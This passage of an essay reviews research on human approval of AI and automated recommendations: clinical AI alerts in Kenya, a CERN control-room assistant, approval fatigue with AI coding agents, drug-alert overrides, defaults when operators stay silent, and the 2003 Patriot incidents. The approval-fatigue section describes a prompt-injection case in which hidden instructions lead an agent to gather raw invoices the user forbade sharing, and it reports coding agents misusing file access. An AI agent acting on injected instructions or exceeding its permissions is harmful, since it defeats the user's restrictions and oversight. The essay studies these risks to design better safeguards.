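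To see whether care improved as well, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March on, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. The same model had much less effect when clinicians were not acting on its alerts. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

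One death during the first month shows why recording acknowledgements still matters. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. The reviewers judged that the death might have been preventable if the clinician had seen and followed this advice. But they could not tell whether the alerts had failed to display or the clinician had disregarded them, because the pop-ups were unreliable and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements.

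A low left-in-red rate does not show that care was good. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment output was red, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. The colours were therefore informative about treatment, but the physicians found no serious error in about a third of the treatments left in red, and found one in about a third of those marked green. The error rate for the choice of tests did not differ by colour. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If that account is right, leaving the alert in red was the correct decision.

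This also makes comparing colleagues' scores risky. The comparison evidently helped persuade clinicians to read the alerts. But clinicians who know that every unresolved red alert counts against them have a reason to follow the model even when they disagree with it, and effective authority requires that they can disagree without penalty. Penda treated the scores as encouragement, and the study does not report that anyone changed a sound decision to improve their score. A fairer measure would separate alerts that clinicians rejected with a reason from those they dismissed without one.

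### The 2026 randomised trial

A second study of the same version tested whether patients did better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinicians could accept, modify or disregard the advice, and the trial added no incentives to follow it.

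The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing which group the clinician was in.

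Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

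In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). None of the trial's six deaths or 27 hospitalisations appeared to be related to the tool. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, suggests that many conditions in primary care clear up with little treatment, so better decisions may change outcomes only slightly.

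The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, which together make up about 92%. It considered 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Then it judged how far the clinician had followed each alert and whether that response was clinically justified.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Response justified | Response not justified |
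|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **284** | **716** |

Only 19.5% of the alerts led to full adoption, and the panel thought the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

### What "justified" can show

On its face, the 28.4% suggests that clinicians used their final authority badly. The panel's findings partly support this, since it found a good reason for only 18 of the 232 complete refusals. This is evidence of under-acceptance, the tendency to reject or ignore correct recommendations. The result also shows that compulsory acknowledgement achieves little, because clinicians had to dismiss a red alert before continuing and still left much of the advice unused.

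However, in 487 of the 716 unjustified responses, about two-thirds, the clinician followed part of the advice rather than refusing it. An alert can contain several suggestions, and a clinician who changes the drug but does not order the extra test has followed it partly. The panel may have been right that the rest mattered, but following only part of an alert is a different failing from ignoring it. In another 15 unjustified responses, the clinician followed the advice in full, so the total also includes some cases of accepting too much.

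The panel reviewed only red alerts, which appear when the model has already found something seriously wrong with the record. The sample excluded visits that went smoothly, so the 72% figure is not the overall rate at which clinicians make bad decisions. Treatment also failed for only about 2% of patients in the whole group, so an unjustified response doesn't necessarily mean that the patient was harmed.

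The judgement also depends on what the clinician wrote down. A clinician may have skipped a test because the patient could not pay for it, or withheld a drug because the pharmacy had run out. If the reason was not recorded, a reviewer cannot distinguish that decision from one made by a clinician who closed the pop-up without reading it. Reviewers also disagree with one another. In the 2025 study, pairs of physicians who rated the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether it contained an error.

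Most importantly, the figure does not show that patients would be safer if the software applied its own advice. About 4% of the red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, and somebody has to catch those. Clinicians using the first version of AI Consult did not do so reliably. In the earlier safety review, the physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and clinicians adopted 25 of them fully and 42 partly, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The same workforce also left good advice unused. Raising the adoption rate alone would correct that, but clinicians might then adopt more bad advice too. A more useful aim is for clinicians to accept good advice more often than bad, which requires them to read an alert and understand the reason for it.

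### A confirmation step for a CERN detector

In Penda's clinics, the software never prescribes anything, so a clinician who agrees with an alert must still carry it out. The confirmation click matters more when the software can act. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) sets out a confirmation procedure for a control room at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The ALICE experiment there cannot record physics data without its Fast Interaction Trigger, a detector that times particle collisions. Operators watch the detector around the clock and often must diagnose faults quickly with incomplete information.

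In the first stage of the plan, the assistant can read sensor data, alarm histories and manuals, but cannot change anything. Later, it would offer a small set of commands that experts have approved in advance, each with fixed limits, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards under known safe conditions. A command would go through these steps:

1. The system checks that the operator's role permits them to use the command.
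2. The assistant proposes the command, explains why in ordinary language and shows a preview of the individual low-level operations.
3. The operator confirms the command in the control panel.
4. Separate software checks the current state of the detector and its equipment. If it finds an unexpected beam condition or a conflicting alarm, for example, it blocks the command and informs the operator.

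The preview addresses the weakness that Olson and Sarter found. A 757 pilot who saw "change runway" and "delete altitude restrictions" listed together before confirming would have a better chance of noticing the second. The final check guards against the operator approving a sound command that the situation makes unsafe. It follows fixed rules and does not rely on the language model, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot change its result. The operator can therefore always stop a command, but approving one does not guarantee that it will run.

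Each safeguard has gaps. The final check can catch only the conditions that engineers thought to include. A list of low-level operations may be complete and still mean little to a tired operator, just as nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the crowded page in the flight computer could not use it. Mermer and colleagues have not yet reported results, but they plan to measure the accuracy of the recommendations, the time operators take to diagnose faults, and operators' workload and trust. They also plan to compare operators' logged commands with the assistant's recommendations, which would show how operators acted on the advice. None of these measures would test whether operators notice a wrong operation in the preview. Researchers could test this by planting a few wrong operations in a simulator, as Olson and Sarter did with clearances.

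## What happens when people approve requests all day

A confirmation step that works well once a shift may stop working when it comes up every few minutes. AI coding agents are the clearest example. These programs write and run software on a developer's computer, and most pause to ask permission before they change files or run commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 products ask for approval during the work. A single task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can trigger dozens of requests. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from answering so many requests.

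### One dangerous request in 200

Suppose a developer answers 200 requests from an AI agent in a day. One would delete the only copy of a customer's data, and the other 199 are harmless. A developer who approves them all without reading them makes the right choice 99.5% of the time. Approving takes one keypress and lets the work continue, while refusing stops the agent and usually means explaining what it should do instead.

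Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people answering approval requests. The median was 16.3 seconds for a short prompt and 38.6 seconds for a screen that also showed everything the agent had done so far. At those speeds, 200 requests would take 54 minutes with the short prompt and 2 hours 9 minutes with the fuller screen.

The reading may be worthwhile. People who saw the short prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. A developer who did as well would save the data on nearly half of all days, so 54 minutes of reading a day is worthwhile if losing the data would set them back more than about two hours. But the developer has to do this reading every day, and it helps only when they spot the dangerous request, because they would approve the harmless ones whether or not they checked them carefully.

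Most refusals, meanwhile, are mistakes. The same people refused 8% of the harmless requests, which in this example would mean about 17 needless refusals a day and at most one correct one. Half the requests in the experiment were malicious, and people who expect only one in 200 to be malicious would probably refuse fewer of both kinds. A developer who keeps finding that refusals delayed work needlessly has a reason to stop refusing.

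A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but the only way to find out is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices.

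### The planted command

Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A developer who faced one dangerous request each working day would catch about one every six working days at the early rate and one a month at the later rate.

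Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall in the share who caught it, from 17% to 5%, compares different people. If the fastest clickers also got through the most prompts, some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue within the session also cannot explain why about five in six of the testers who saw the command early missed it. They may have picked up the habit of approving in other work.

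The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They had nothing of their own to lose, and they may not have known what was normal there. Developers protecting their own code might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic published the result to justify changing its product so that an automated check replaces most of these prompts by default (the check blocked 89% of the same commands). The company therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, also warns that the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

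Many users had already weakened the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

### Single permissions and whole plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole task, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan arrives before the work starts, describes the result in terms the user cares about, and there is only one to read.

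The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users read plans closely enough to disagree with them. The 3% rate for single commands is weaker evidence of close reading. The difference doesn't show that people are thirteen times better at spotting danger in a plan, because someone who rejects a plan may simply want a different design, and most single commands deserve approval anyway.

### Rules that people write in advance

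Another way to reduce the number of requests is to let people settle some beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar entries and an airport trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven overreached, going beyond what the user had asked for, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

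One group approved or refused every action. A second group answered ten requests picked out by a language model, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they blocked only 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for those who answered every request and 54% for those who had the language model's help. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the rule writers and those who answered every request was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with those who had the language model's help was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules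 did not clearly save time, because writing them took up much of the time participants saved by answering fewer requests.

The rules prevented so little overreach because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take a particular action, but an "ask" rule later led to a request for it. Participants approved 24 of those requests.

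Yan points out that choosing "ask" blocks nothing by itself, although it looks cautious. For private information, "never" would have stopped two overreaching actions without blocking any useful ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants could not have known what would happen that day, so keeping the decision open was reasonable at the time.

These results count against the idea that people will read more carefully if they get fewer requests. Eighteen requests in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, yet even the group that answered all of them let through 40% of the overreach. The rule-writers were even more lenient, but Yan's experiment doesn't show why, because they saw only the requests their own rules sent back. Perhaps writing rules made them feel a safeguard was already in place. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, although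 one group had noticeably less protection. The day was simulated, however, so nobody's own money or messages were at stake.

Yan suggests narrower rules based on repeated answers. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could offer a rule that allows those messages but still asks about new recipients. Such a rule would remove requests that the person has in effect already decided. It has to stay narrow because, as Wang and colleagues point out, each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and current products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

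### Showing what a request adds up to

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful request if the reason to refuse it doesn't appear in the request. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the invoices the user said not to share.

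In the experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens and answered 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The last column of the table shows how long 200 requests a day would take at each median time.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Time for 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 54 min |
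| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1 h 18 min |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2 h 9 min |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1 h 51 min |

The consequence screen showed the user's restriction verbatim, followed by a single statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The screen did not label this a violation, so the reviewer had to compare the statement with the restriction. The reviewer could also open the log entries behind the statement.

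Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it by consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people did equally badly with both screens, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

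The better screen would add almost an hour to the developer's day, and it helps only if the developer keeps reading it. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare, and they did not test their screen under those conditions. The screen is therefore better suited to a few important requests than to all 200.

### Drug alerts

Hospital staff have been clicking past software warnings for decades. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, the prescribing software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. Overriding is the easiest way to continue working, so doctors get into the habit of rejecting the software's advice, as happened with many of AI Consult's red alerts. The coding agent's user gets into the habit of accepting requests for the same reason.

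*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an overall override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90% and reports that the rate stayed high even after changes that greatly reduced the number of alerts.

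Many of these overrides are good decisions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that expert reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interactions. These ranges are too wide to give a typical figure, but they show that the kind of alert matters. One common reason for an override was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which is often a sound reason to ignore an allergy warning. Another was "will monitor", from which a later reader can learn little about whether the doctor weighed the risk.

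An override rate of 80% could therefore mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that the software produces many poor ones. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. It recommends measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is closer to evidence of fatigue than any override rate, although it covers a single session and compares different people.

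Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them, because an alert overridden four times out of five still changes one in five of the prescriptions that trigger it. Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported that alerts improved prescribing.

### A stop that is hard to override

Hospitals can make warnings harder to dismiss if people click past them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes one hospital's system, in which mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54.2% and reminders about 1%. The levels covered different kinds of problem, which could also explain the difference. Mandatory alerts made up less than 3% of the total.

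Brian Strom and colleagues tested such a stop in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. According to *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), the software blocked the order when a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already on the other. To get past the block, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, the prevention of a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians in the comparison group saw no alert, but a pharmacist phoned them about the risk under the existing policy.

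An order counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 blocked orders, compared with 13.5% of 148 similar orders in the other group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. Only 55 clinicians triggered the 194 alerts over about six months, so a stop can apparently become less effective even when each person rarely sees it.

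The hospital's ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the group with the stop had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk too serious to continue. It had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

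The researchers could not tell whether the stop did more good than harm, because they did not know how many bleeds it had prevented. It worked by making one answer slow and difficult, which held up doctors who had a good reason for that answer as well as those who had not read the alert. These four patients faced delays even though there were two ways around the stop.

### Fewer, larger approvals

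An alternative is to ask less often and show more each time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access. The user's review of requests was among the causes in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For instance, a developer who approves an ordinary-looking command to build a program may also approve a hidden script that reads their passwords.

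Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that leaves most approvals until an AI agent has finished working. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files, then shows the user which files the agent added, changed or deleted so the user can accept or discard the result. Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

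They also tried 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. The agent saw a list of the changed files after each command, and in eight tasks it noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three it took the damage for normal behaviour, leaving the changes on hold for the user to reject. But no human reviewers took part, so the experiment does not show whether a person would have rejected them. In one of the three, a setup script had replaced the project's settings with standard ones, which a hurried developer might also take for normal behaviour.

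Suppose that 180 of the 200 requests in the example are edits that the developer can undo. The system could group these into four reviews of 45 edits each and ask about the other 20 requests separately. The developer would then have 24 decisions to make, and could spend more than two minutes on each in the 54 minutes that 200 quick answers would take. They would also see related changes side by side, which makes it easier to notice when several harmless-looking steps together do something forbidden.

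When many edits are grouped into one approval, a dangerous edit may be one of 45 on the same screen. A developer who scrolls to the bottom and carelessly accepts lets all of them through, whereas a careless answer to a small request lets through only one. Larger approvals therefore need a summary that lists deletions and unexpected changes first, and the developer must be able to reject one change without losing the rest. If the developer instead approves a plan at the start, the approval covers only what the agent intends to do, and the agent may later run a command that wasn't in the plan.

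Reviewers can approve edits in groups when the edits can wait and be reversed. Sending invoices to an auditor, deleting a live database or closing a valve in a chemical plant each needs a separate request, because a review at the end of the shift would come too late. The screen should show enough of the history for the reviewer to judge each request. If the designer also makes these requests hard to override, there must be a fast route for urgent cases, such as a patient who needs an antibiotic that night.

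## Time limits, and what happens when nobody answers

At 03:10 the assistant in the chemical plant asks for permission to close the inlet valve. The vessel will overflow at 03:19. If the operator is out checking a pump and doesn't answer, the assistant follows a choice its designers made long before. They set a *time limit*, the period after which the request lapses or triggers a set response, and a *default on silence*, which is what the assistant does at that point. There are four basic defaults.

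| Default | What the assistant does at the time limit | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Leaves the valve open and the request on the screen | The vessel overflows, or the operator returns at 03:40 and approves a closure that no longer makes sense |
| Act | Closes the valve | Nobody has checked the advice, and the closure damages the pump upstream |
| Escalate | Calls the shift supervisor | The supervisor is hard to reach, knows less about the night's events, or assumes the operator is dealing with it |
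| Withdraw | Cancels the request | The level keeps rising, but the screen no longer asks anyone to act |

Holding the request and withdrawing it both leave the valve open. The operator can still approve a held request late, but after a withdrawal needs a new recommendation based on current readings. Withdrawal suits advice that goes out of date quickly, as long as the alarm about the rising level stays on.

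The operator's time limit depends on what has to happen if they don't answer. An assistant might ask the operator at 03:10 to approve closing a valve that must be shut by 03:19. If the valve takes a minute to close, and the supervisor needs four minutes to pick up the phone and decide, the assistant has to call the supervisor by 03:14. That leaves the operator four minutes to answer.

### What silence can mean

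An operator who does not answer may agree with the recommendation and see no need to reply. They may be away from the desk or too busy with other alarms to read the message, or it may never have reached the screen. They may also have read it and still be comparing gauges before they decide. Closing the valve follows the operator's wishes only in the first case, and in the last it takes the decision away from them while they are still making it.

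People also stay silent when they can see a problem but do not know what to do. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) cites a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults grow because they could not tell how intervening would interfere with the automatic correction. A designer would have been wrong to take their silence as consent.

An acknowledgement shows that the message arrived. A reply that means "wait", such as the STANDBY that pilots can send to air traffic control by data link, shows that someone is working on an answer. Neither signal indicates what the answer will be, so the assistant still needs a default in case the answer takes too long.

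### When acting on silence does less harm than holding

Suppose acting on a correct recommendation prevents harm *H*, and acting on a wrong one causes harm *W*. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is correct, given that nobody has answered.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | No harm | *W* |
| Assistant holds | *H* | No harm |

Holding does harm only if the recommendation is right, so its expected harm is *pH*. Acting does harm only if the recommendation is wrong, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pH*, which rearranges to:

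*p* > *W* / (*H* + *W*)

If an overflow counts as 10 units of harm and a damaged pump as 90, the threshold is 90/100, or 90%. At *p* = 95%, holding causes 9.5 units of harm on average and acting causes 4.5, so the assistant should act. At *p* = 80%, holding causes 8 and acting causes 18, so it should hold. If the overflow counted as 90 and the damaged pump as 10, the threshold would be 10%.

The words "given that nobody has answered" matter a great deal. Imagine that the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and 920 are right. Its accuracy of 92% is just above the threshold, but the accuracy of the *unanswered* recommendations depends on why they went unanswered:

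- If operators miss messages only because they are out of the room, the unanswered ones are no better or worse than the rest. The figure stays at 92%, and acting is slightly better.
- If operators answer clear cases at once and hesitate over puzzling ones, they might leave 10% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones unanswered. That makes 92 right and 24 wrong, or 79%, and the assistant should hold.
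- If operators watch closely and veto half of the wrong recommendations but none of the right ones, 920 right and 40 wrong go unanswered. That is 96%, and acting is clearly better.

The same assistant, with the same accuracy, should therefore act in one control room and wait in another, and a designer cannot determine which by testing only the software. The default may also change how operators behave. If they know the valve will close anyway, they have less reason to answer, so their silence carries less information than it did when the designer measured it.

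### Escalation and partial actions

At *p* = 80%, the expected harm from holding is 8. Suppose the assistant instead calls the supervisor, who answers in time 70% of the time and then decides correctly 90% of the time. If the assistant holds whenever the supervisor doesn't answer, the expected harm falls to 4.2, about half. But the call takes time. If the delay means that a correct closure prevents only half the overflow damage, the expected harm rises to 6.7, and escalating is only a little better than holding. The assistant also still needs a default, since the supervisor may not answer either.

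A partial action changes the calculation more. Suppose the assistant halves the flow through the inlet instead of stopping it. If the recommendation was right, this prevents half the harm, leaving 5. If it was wrong, the pump suffers a brief disturbance, also with a harm of 5. The expected harm is therefore 5 whatever the value of *p*, which is better than holding when *p* is above 50% and better than full closure when *p* is below about 94%. So when nobody answers, the assistant may be right to throttle the valve even if it should not close it.

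A partial action can also give the supervisor more time to answer. If nothing is leaving the vessel, halving the inflow at 03:14 turns the remaining five minutes into ten. This only helps if the action is easy to undo and engineers have checked beforehand that the pump can tolerate the lower flow.

### Air traffic controllers who would step in only for exceptions

The calculation assumes that a person can intervene at any point before the time limit. Dekker and Woods found that there may be no good moment to intervene. They studied "free flight", a 1990s plan under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in only for exceptions.

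Four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher (who follows an airline's flights from the ground) learned the proposed rules and worked through a fictional incident. Two streams of traffic were converging, and one aircraft had just announced a climb when it lost its radio and altitude reporting, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft at once, but others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would space the aircraft further apart than necessary. Requiring every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would overwhelm the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the first few aircraft might put them in the path of those behind, whose pilots would still be choosing their own routes. A general warning was of little use because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the end,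 one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the pilots could see the aircraft better on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, controllers do not know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many. This slows traffic and is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. Later, controllers know which aircraft are affected, but assessing the problem has used up time they needed to solve it, so they can instruct only a few aircraft and must take over in the middle of a worsening situation.

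The study was small and presented the incident on maps and still radar pictures, with no time limit. It shows which difficulties experienced people saw in the plan, but it doesn't measure how often they would have intervened too late. Still, the group could not agree on when or how to intervene even without time pressure, and real traffic would have been harder.

An alarm that signals when the controller should take over does not solve the problem, because somebody has to choose its threshold. A low threshold triggers the alarm before there is much evidence, while a high one delays the takeover until the situation is already bad. Experience may not help much either. Controllers tend to intervene earlier after a near miss, but a successful early intervention leaves no evidence of whether it was necessary, so they may drift back to waiting.

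Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine keep reporting how hard it is working to stay on target, so that the person can look into a problem before it becomes urgent. In the chemical plant, an automatic level controller could show that it is opening the drain further and further to keep the level steady. The operator would then have some idea of the problem before the assistant asked for a decision.

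### The Patriot missile in 2003

The power to approve or veto an action may give operators little control when they have only seconds to decide, as with the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, as at level 6 of the 1978 scale. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, writes that automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

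During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired at 11 targets. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that nine were enemy ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, whose three crew members died.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. Its identification transponder had failed without the crew's knowledge. As it began to descend, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) states that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that they launched a missile.

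This was a rushed approval rather than a late veto. Holding fire would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was coming at them, so holding fire looked like the dangerous choice. They also had little to check the classification against, because much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, with no negligence.

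After that, commanders tried to add time for a second look. They left units in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile, which Hawley says was a false detection caused by radar interference. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare. But only the standby setting had kept the automatic mode from firing, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

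In that account, an order to prepare worked as an approval, and the only veto left was to abort the missile in flight. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so, which he considered unfair hindsight. US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), instead describes two batteries and a command centre that each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed. The centre then ordered the launch. If that version is right, people explicitly approved the shot, relying on sources that had all made the same mistake.

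The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, concluded that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, it faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification produces dangerous false alarms, which lowers the chance that any given alarm is right.

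That chance also differed by type of target. Of the ten targets that units engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. The one they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These numbers are far too small for a reliable estimate, but the British inquiry gives a reason to expect a difference. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. A default that is reasonable for one kind of alarm may therefore be reckless for another.

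The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Air Force went further after the second incident and forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. The board also wanted better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. These help even when the crew has no extra time, because they reduce the number of wrong recommendations that reach it.

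### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

When a fault leaves little time to respond, nuclear designers rely on automatic systems rather than operators. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, calls for safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, so that the plant stays safe for that long without human action. Operators may start a safety system themselves during that time, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct safety action.

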